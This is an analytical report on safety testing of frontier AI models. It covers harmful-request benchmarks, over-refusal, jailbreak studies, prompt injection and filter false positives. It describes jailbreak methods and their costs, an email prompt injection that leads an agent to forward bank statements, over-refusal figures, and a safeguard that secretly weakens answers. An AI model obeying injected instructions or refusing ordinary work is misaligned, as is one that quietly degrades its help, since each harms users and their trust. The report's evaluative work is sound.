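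A pass also means only that the answer broke no rule, so a curt refusal to help with a violent request and a thoughtful reply that calms the user down could both pass.

Older tests became much less useful because models passed nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, responded harmlessly to 99.78% of the harmful requests in its standard test. A better model could show almost no improvement on that score, and a slightly worse one might differ by only a few answers. OpenAI built harder tests because its standard ones had the same problem.

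### Hard cases from real conversations

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The table shows the share of answers that passed in the July tests, which OpenAI ran without its filters. Sol, Terra and Luna are the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
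|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Nonviolent crime | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Hate and harassment | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
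| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Like OpenAI's recall figures for its filters, these scores come from deliberately difficult cases and don't measure performance on ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way can also make a new model look better than it is. If engineers collect prompts that the current model gets wrong, a new model that is no better overall may still score higher on them because it fails on different prompts.

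All three new models did worse than GPT-5.5 on gore. OpenAI acknowledges this exception to its finding that the GPT-5.6 models perform much like their predecessors. The category covers graphic or gratuitously gory content. It excludes violent roleplay and help with committing violence, which OpenAI tests under violent crime. The drop therefore matters to users who don't want to read graphic descriptions of injuries, but it isn't evidence that the models became more helpful to people who want to commit violence. ChatGPT also applies extra limits on gore and sexual content for users it believes may be under 18.

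The number of prompts determines how much of the drop could be due to chance, but OpenAI doesn't give it alongside the scores. The gore set probably has 65 prompts, because the gore scores for all seven models in OpenAI's full table correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 65. For example, 80.0% is 52 passes, 70.8% is 46 and 58.5% is 38. No smaller set fits all the scores, and the next size that does is 130.

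If the set has 65 prompts and each model answered each one once, Sol passed six fewer than GPT-5.5. The 95% confidence interval for Sol's score is about 59% to 80%, so its true pass rate on such prompts could be close to GPT-5.5's. Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models, passed 13 and 14 fewer than GPT-5.5, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence for a real decline is therefore good for Terra and Luna but weak for Sol. With 130 prompts, Sol's interval would narrow to about 62% to 78%, and the evidence for a decline would be stronger.

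The same reasoning suggests that the extremism set could have as few as 53 prompts. Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5, from 92.5% to 96.2%, would then be a difference of two answers. Readers would not have to infer the number of prompts if developers printed it next to each score.

The newer GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Sol or better across OpenAI's safety evaluations. In the tests that combine text with images, Sol had passed at least 97.5% in every category. Astra generally did better, except for a drop on hateful content that was not statistically significant.

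### Long conversations and mental health

A model might respond well to a user's first message about a painful subject, then gradually start agreeing with the user's hopeless view of their life over an hour of conversation. Testing with single prompts would miss this, so OpenAI also tests the model in long conversations with simulated users. Their replies are realistic but designed to cause trouble, and they respond to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with the policy.

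| Subject | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |

Sol almost completely corrected GPT-5.5's poor result on mental health but not on self-harm, where about one message in seven still broke the policy. The cheaper Terra did considerably better on self-harm, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer here. Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on the hard self-harm cases in the Production Benchmarks, so self-harm results would have seemed to be improving steadily if that were the only test.

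At a rate of one harmful message in seven, only about 21% of ten-reply conversations would contain no harmful replies if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the true share is likely to be higher. A per-message score can't show how many simulated users received at least one harmful reply, which may be the more important number for vulnerable people.

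Some users never state what they intend. Someone might mention losing a job, then giving away a pet, then ask about the height of a bridge. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It also tested the model with "safety context", a system that combines warning signs from different conversations. Astra improved significantly on all of these tests. The tests with safety context are closer to what a ChatGPT user experiences, while those without it show how well the model detects danger on its own.

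OpenAI tests teenagers' conversations separately, using stricter rules. If a user is known or predicted to be under 18, Astra should not engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for teenagers in place, so the results depend partly on recognising that the user is a teenager. A child using an adult's account might not get the same protections.

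OpenAI has worked on these conversations for more than a year. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. GPT-5.5's scores fell months later, so such gains don't necessarily last from one model to the next.

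Avoiding violations is also a low bar for a conversation about mental health. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, argues that most tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad criteria fixed in advance. They give little information about the much more common conversations about stress, a difficult relationship or a friend who needs support. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover this wider range, and made it open so other developers can use it. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers both MentalHealthBench and the simulated conversations. Keeping both makes sense because a model could give warm, useful answers in ordinary conversations and still fail when a user pushes it towards something dangerous.

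### Forecasts from replayed traffic

Hard cases can show where a model fails, but not how often users will encounter a failure. To estimate that rate, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes the final reply and has the new model write a replacement. A grader then labels the replacements, and OpenAI calculates how many in every 100,000 break each policy.

OpenAI piloted the method with GPT-5.4, using conversations stripped of identifying details. By July it had tested the method more thoroughly and used it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not on Terra or Luna. It sampled GPT-5.5 conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded any with images or other media.

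OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. Overall, it expected Sol's replies to break its rules about as often as GPT-5.5's. Two changes were statistically significant: disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

Replayed traffic showed a rise in sexual content that the hard cases did not. On the hard cases, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 in this category, at 94.8% against 94.4%. A model can get better at the difficult cases its developer collected while getting worse at ordinary ones the developer did not think to include. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the rise did not materially change Sol's overall risk.

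The result might also be due to chance. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for making several comparisons. At that level, about one comparison in ten would look like a change even if nothing had changed, so one false alarm among ten categories would not be surprising.

OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had originally done. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 60 violations might mean an actual count between 50 and 72. That is accurate enough to detect a doubling but not a change of a few per cent. The check also can't cover changes in how people use ChatGPT after a release. For instance, if a new model is better at fiction, more people may ask it for explicit stories. OpenAI also could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release,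 because it had since changed the method too much.

The new model writes only the last reply and the old model wrote the rest of the conversation, so the method can also miss problems that the new model would have created gradually, such as encouraging a user to depend on it. The simulated conversations are better for finding these problems, though their users are artificial.

Replayed traffic also has the advantage that real conversations look less like tests. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the method made models less likely to detect that they were being evaluated. This should make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only when it detects a test.

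Even very low rates matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI says more than a billion people use it each week. If each of them received just one reply a week, a rate of 0.02% would mean 200,000 disallowed responses on mental health. Filters would stop some of these, since the forecasts describe the model's output before filtering.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic also tests single requests and longer conversations, and has separate tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and election integrity. Some of the single requests are harmless, so the same chapter covers failures to refuse and failures to help.

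Anthropic's recent results have not improved steadily from model to model. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 performed much like earlier models overall but did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also saw room for improvement in parts of child safety. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In longer conversations, Opus 5 was about as safe as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but it did better on elections, giving fewer failed and borderline responses in a new set of long conversations. In September, Anthropic described the results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

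Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted in conversations about harm reduction, which means making a dangerous activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway. For example, if a user says they will take a drug whatever the model advises, a warning about a deadly combination could save their life, but three further paragraphs on doses might help them take more. A grader that only checks whether the model should have answered would miss this excess detail.

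Anthropic handled most of the June regressions by changing the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for later models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It also made Opus 5 safer on claude.ai than through the API, the connection that other companies use to build products, which Anthropic tested with no system prompt. Changing the system prompt is a quick fix for Anthropic's own users, but a company that builds a companion app on Claude has to write suitable instructions itself, so its users may get less careful answers from the same model.

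### Refusing too much

To measure over-refusal, testers include harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, an academic benchmark, pairs them with similarly worded harmful requests. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, but not how to kill a person. Testers need both results because a model that refuses both requests is probably reacting to the word "kill", while one that answers both isn't taking enough account of the user's intent.

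Over-refusal rates can rise even when safety scores are excellent. Opus 4.5 did very well on harmful requests but refused 0.23% of the harmless ones in Anthropic's test, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both rates are low, though Opus 4.5's is more than four times as high. Its refusals were concentrated in subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where a student or journalist might use the same words as a criminal.

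OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while being more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Such caveats, like a warning about violence in an answer about sharpening a kitchen knife, are a milder form of over-refusal that a test would miss if it counted only outright refusals.

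Independent testers have begun to combine results on harmful and harmless requests into one score. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models. Four of its five tests are versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own and checks whether models still refuse when requests use common tricks.

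The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests about the same kinds of harm that it answers. It gives more weight to refusals because it concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. If refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, a model that refused everything would still score 67. With the same weighting, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 92, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 96%. A children's education company might want the model that refuses more harmful requests and a newsroom the one that answers more harmless ones, so both should look at the separate rates before the combined score.

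The range of subjects is also narrow. Artificial Analysis lists self-harm, child safety, offensive hacking and weapons (such as chemical and biological ones) among the risks it covers. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where people disagree about the right answer, though it plans to add some of them later. This makes the grades easier to defend, but it excludes many of the requests on which models are most likely to be too strict or too lenient, so a high score is not evidence that a model handles a political argument well.

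Comparisons between companies need particular care because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may apply filters, but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. These setups reflect what a motivated attacker could do with each type of model. But a company that adds its own filter to an open-weight model could have a safer product than the index suggests.

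Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's API. This distinction gives some idea of how much protection would remain if the API's filter failed. It also helps developers fix over-refusal, because retraining the model won't stop a separate filter from blocking harmless requests.

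## How hard are the safeguards to break?

Expert testers can still break the best safeguards, but doing so can now take hours instead of minutes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a way past every system it had tested by December 2025, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Other leading models have much weaker safeguards. In July 2026, researchers estimated that an attacker with an automated toolkit could spend less than $300 to find a reliable jailbreak for either of two such models.

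### Who attacks, and what counts as success

Company staff have the most inside information. OpenAI's red teamers can read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so they can see why an attack failed and adjust it. They also run automated searches, in which one program writes and repeatedly improves attacks against another. OpenAI calls its latest attacking program GPT-Red.

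Firms hired to test the safeguards use both human experts and their own software. OpenAI gives them a special connection that shows which layer of the safeguards blocked an attack. Government institutes can get more access. In an update on its work with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI says this access included unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some protections removed, and the option to switch off individual layers.

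Members of the public can attack models in contests. Gray Swan, a security firm, has run 19 since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking.

Government testers have inside information that makes attacks easier to find, so an outsider would probably need longer. But outsiders have no deadline, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, others can copy it.

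Testers also define success differently. The loosest definition counts any single prohibited answer, while a stricter one counts only universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also checks whether the model remains competent, because disguising a request well enough to get past the safeguards may confuse the model into giving a useless answer. Its hired testers first look for attacks that work on several examples, then try them on long hacking tasks. When a developer reports no qualifying jailbreak, testers may still have obtained some prohibited answers.

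### OpenAI's models since spring

The UK institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The best attack it found left the model's hacking ability almost intact. The original safeguards cut the attack's success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, and later fixes cut it to zero.

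The UK institute's testers kept finding universal cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. The testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that enforces them, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks the testers reported.

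The two results suggest that computing power can't yet replace expert attackers. An automated search is good at refining the kinds of attack its designers thought of, but a person can try other kinds. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement, at least in the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested several models without their filters on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and the table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

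| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement looks larger than it is because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8% doesn't mean it would answer most dangerous biology questions. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's gains may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

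Astra could have learned to resist only the attackers it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had kept out of training. OpenAI reports only the combined scores, but even if every failure came from that half, Astra would have refused about 95% of its high-risk biology prompts and 83% of its cybersecurity prompts. So most of the improvement must carry over to the held-out attacker.

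OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. Jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. New searches found others that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four hired firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI counted 200,000 GPU hours for one part of this effort, but that excludes the attacking programs' computing, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

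GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks than the version before it, though Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. The two came out only about two and a half months apart, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

### What Anthropic means by a critical jailbreak

Anthropic reported in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it had not found a critical jailbreak. It uses the term for an attack that unlocks abilities the user could not otherwise get, works across a broad range of harmful tasks, is easy to turn into real harm, and is easy to discover.

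This definition helps Anthropic decide what to fix first, since a trick that gets one mildly dangerous answer is less urgent than a method that turns Fable into a hacking tool. But a jailbreak that is powerful, broad and easy to use could still fall outside the definition because it is hard to find. A well-funded group might find it anyway, and anyone could use it once someone posted it online. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also reported how many jailbreaks had three of the four properties.

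Outside tests of Fable 5.1 were still encouraging. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Its best candidate jailbreaks split a task into pieces that the filters allow, but less capable models could also have helped with those pieces. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried 6,700 prompts without success.

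Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever an approach failed. It succeeded in 4.5% of cases against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. But in long conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses through the API fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1.

The gap between Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable and the few hours the UK institute needed for GPT-5.6 doesn't show that Fable is much harder to break. Different people did the testing, and the UK team had detailed information about OpenAI's defences. A fair comparison needs the same attacks on every model.

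### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran such a comparison in July. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split known jailbreak methods into 67 components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They recombined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer designed another 500.

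The researchers used 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They tested each attack on a small sample first, then tested only those that did well on the full set. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
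|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost of breaking Grok's safeguards fell to $24 for cybersecurity alone, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it. However, an experienced attacker would need far fewer tries. About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok, compared with more than three in four of an expert's attacks.

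Grok and Gemini clearly failed, but the results do not prove that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. The attack components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, finding no successes in 1,000 random draws shows only that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations would work, so 300,000 attacks could still succeed. FAR.AI also did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks are often more powerful.

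The UK institute's results show how much this omission matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the institute's experts had developed one in six hours. They also repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards, and someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June. Passing FAR.AI's test therefore means a model resists widely known methods that require few resources. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that any developer could meet by copying defences its competitors already use.

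The method probably undercounts jailbreaks as well. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic graders with human labels on 600 examples. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, so it would not count as universal.

In biology, the graders missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The graders must miss fewer successes on some attacks, since FAR.AI counted ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI's finding of no such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more so.

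The human labellers were not weapons experts. They checked that an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but did not check that its instructions would work. So FAR.AI measured whether the models complied, and a jailbroken model might still give instructions that fail.

The gap between the models probably depends more on how much their developers invested in safeguards than on how capable the models are. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards that is still capable enough, so strong safeguards on Fable do little good if someone can get equally useful instructions from a competitor's model for $58.

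### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models are generally easier to break than closed ones. Davies reports that they were about 15 times easier to compromise. In Gray Swan's November contest, attempts succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family (11.4%), and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

Chinese models have done badly in some tests, though the clearest government figures date from September 2025, when CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. Researchers can jailbreak DeepSeek's newer models too. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of its harmful requests and to write the sample answers behind its grading rubrics.

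A commercial index from F5, which sells security products, shows a smaller gap. In August, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 93.18, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini 92.37. So a Chinese or open-weight model isn't always easier to break than an American closed one. Overall, though, F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) finds that open-weight models are catching up in ability but not in security. It also ranks Grok 4.5, a closed model, last in security.

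Jailbreak scores matter less for open-weight models, because someone who has trained away a model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. A good score shows that such a model resists casual misuse, but is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

### What a small success rate adds up to

Gray Swan tests how well the safeguards of 54 models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This chance is low for the newest models, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The first column of figures below comes from Gray Swan, and the other two follow from the formula.

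| Model and subject | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

A model that stops 98.6% of attempts would probably fail at least once against someone who tried 100 times. The difference between the two models nearly disappears with enough attempts, so it matters most when an attacker can make only a few.

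Real attempts, however, are not independent. An unskilled attacker who keeps making small changes to the same disguised request could fail 100 times in a row, while a skilled one can reuse whatever works.

Gray Swan's November contest shows this pattern. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of these succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, only about 6% of people who made 100 attempts would never succeed. Yet 74% of participants never broke a model, even though the average was more than 1,200 attempts each. Many of them probably gave up early, but skill must also have mattered, since the 1,179 who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. The formula therefore overestimates most attackers' chances of success and underestimates those of the best attackers.

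It also leaves out account bans, which limit how often someone can try. Suppose a developer bans an account after ten suspicious attempts. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would have a 13% chance of getting chemical weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra before the ban, and would need ten accounts to reach 76%. OpenAI treats repeated attempts to get certain kinds of dangerous help as a warning sign, so even failed attempts can expose an attacker.

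Bans also have limits, because an attacker may have several accounts or steal someone else's, and a person who has copied a working jailbreak needs few attempts. But a ban can help even after a jailbreak has worked, if the developer notices the jailbreak before the attacker has everything they need.

### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their inbox, and one email might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The user is the victim, and the attacker may not have an account that the developer could ban. Forwarding a document is also a normal task, so filters that look for weapons or malware may not flag it.

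Models have become much better at ignoring malicious instructions that reach them through search results and other tools. On OpenAI's test of these attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3%, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0%. OpenAI retired that test with GPT-6 Astra because the scores had become too high to be useful. On its newer test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means about two in every 1,000 attacks still succeed.

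OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or spend money without permission. Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra with its safeguards on.

That is about a threefold improvement, whereas OpenAI's own test suggests an 18-fold drop in failures. The tests measure success differently, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's test also probably favours Astra, because it used GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had trained Astra to resist. Gray Swan's figure is the better guide to how Astra would do against human attackers.

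In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American models tested to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 found a weakness that its misuse filters had helped to create. When the filters flag a request, an older model answers it, and that model may be worse at ignoring hidden instructions. In a web browser, 2.64% of attacks on Fable's agents succeeded, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model, nearly always Claude Opus 4.8. With a protective setting called auto mode, no attacks succeeded. Anthropic could also reduce the problem by falling back to a more resistant model, or by letting users choose to have the task stop instead.

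## What do filters cost legitimate users, and how are they changed after release?

Most people who use the leading models rarely trigger a filter, but biologists and security specialists can trigger one in much of their work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In one set of independent tests, the filters blocked nearly every question on biology or cybersecurity. Developers keep changing filters after release. In Fable 5's first two months, Anthropic made a hidden safeguard visible, tightened the cybersecurity filter and then loosened the biology filter.

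### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose users send a billion messages, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. A filter catches 94.8% of the harmful messages, the recall OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 in biology, and wrongly blocks an assumed 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
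|---|---|---|
| Sent | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,480 | 999,990 |
| Let through | 520 | 998,990,010 |

Under 1% of the blocks would be correct. A second, slower check of the flagged messages can improve this a lot. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful messages and cleared 98% of the harmless ones, the system would block 9,006 harmful messages and about 20,000 harmless ones, so 31% of its blocks would be correct. Recall would fall to about 90%, unless the developer made the first check more sensitive. A real second check would probably clear fewer than 98% of the harmless messages, since the ones that reach it look most like harmful ones.

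In this example, wrong blocks are also much easier to measure than missed harm. If specialists labelled a random sample of 1,000 blocked messages, they could estimate the share of correct blocks to within about three percentage points. But the 520 missed messages are mixed in with 999 million others, or about one in 1.9 million. That would explain why developers measure recall on specially built test sets, but not why they don't publish false positive rates from live traffic.

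### What the launch figures leave out

Anthropic based its figure of under 5% on early data. The figure covers every session in which a filter was triggered, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't a false positive rate. If every session had a 5% chance of a block, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. But the figure is an average over very different users, and a virologist might see several blocks a day while a novelist might never see one.

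OpenAI's main figure is a roughly tenfold rise in the potentially harmful cyber activity that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block. This figure is even harder to interpret, because "potentially harmful" can include legitimate security work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users, so it lets them retry on a weaker model, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

Outsiders can at least count how often filters block their own questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from several testing organisations, including Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published by an anonymous tester, reports a smaller experiment using harmless multiple-choice exam questions.

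| Test of Fable 5 | Share blocked or passed to a weaker model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Anonymous test, high-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Anonymous test, virology | 11 of 15 |
| Anonymous test, college chemistry | 9 of 15 |
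| Anonymous test, college medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Anonymous test, computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Anonymous test, mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

These results are consistent with Anthropic's 5% figure because most sessions don't involve biology or hacking. The anonymous test asked about textbook concepts, while the filter may react mainly to code and practical tasks, which could explain why the two cybersecurity results seem to conflict.

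The blocked biology questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that stood in for Fable, answered all 120 questions when the tester asked it directly. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. But the filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so it is clearly blocking a lot of ordinary coursework.

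How much a block affects a user depends on what they get instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% in Vals AI's test when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted blocks as failures. Opus must have correctly answered more than a third of the test, which suggests that a student using Fable for exam questions would have lost very little. The loss is greater for work that needs the stronger model. Companies that connect through the API also get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on, and the anonymous tester warns that one refusal can halt a larger job involving several agents.

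Some users also lost some privacy. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic, including from business customers, to be kept for 30 days to help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives. It said it would not train models on the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### The safeguard users weren't meant to see

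Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic designed to be invisible. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations or make small changes to its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

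Anthropic gave a practical reason for hiding the safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) a day later. People can reword a request until a visible filter stops blocking it, so the filter has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden filter can be much narrower and make very few mistakes.

That reasoning leaves out the effect on everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that critics thought a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. If some answers are secretly made worse, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning has reason to suspect interference. A researcher could also build an experiment on deliberately weakened advice. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that if the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading company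 should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

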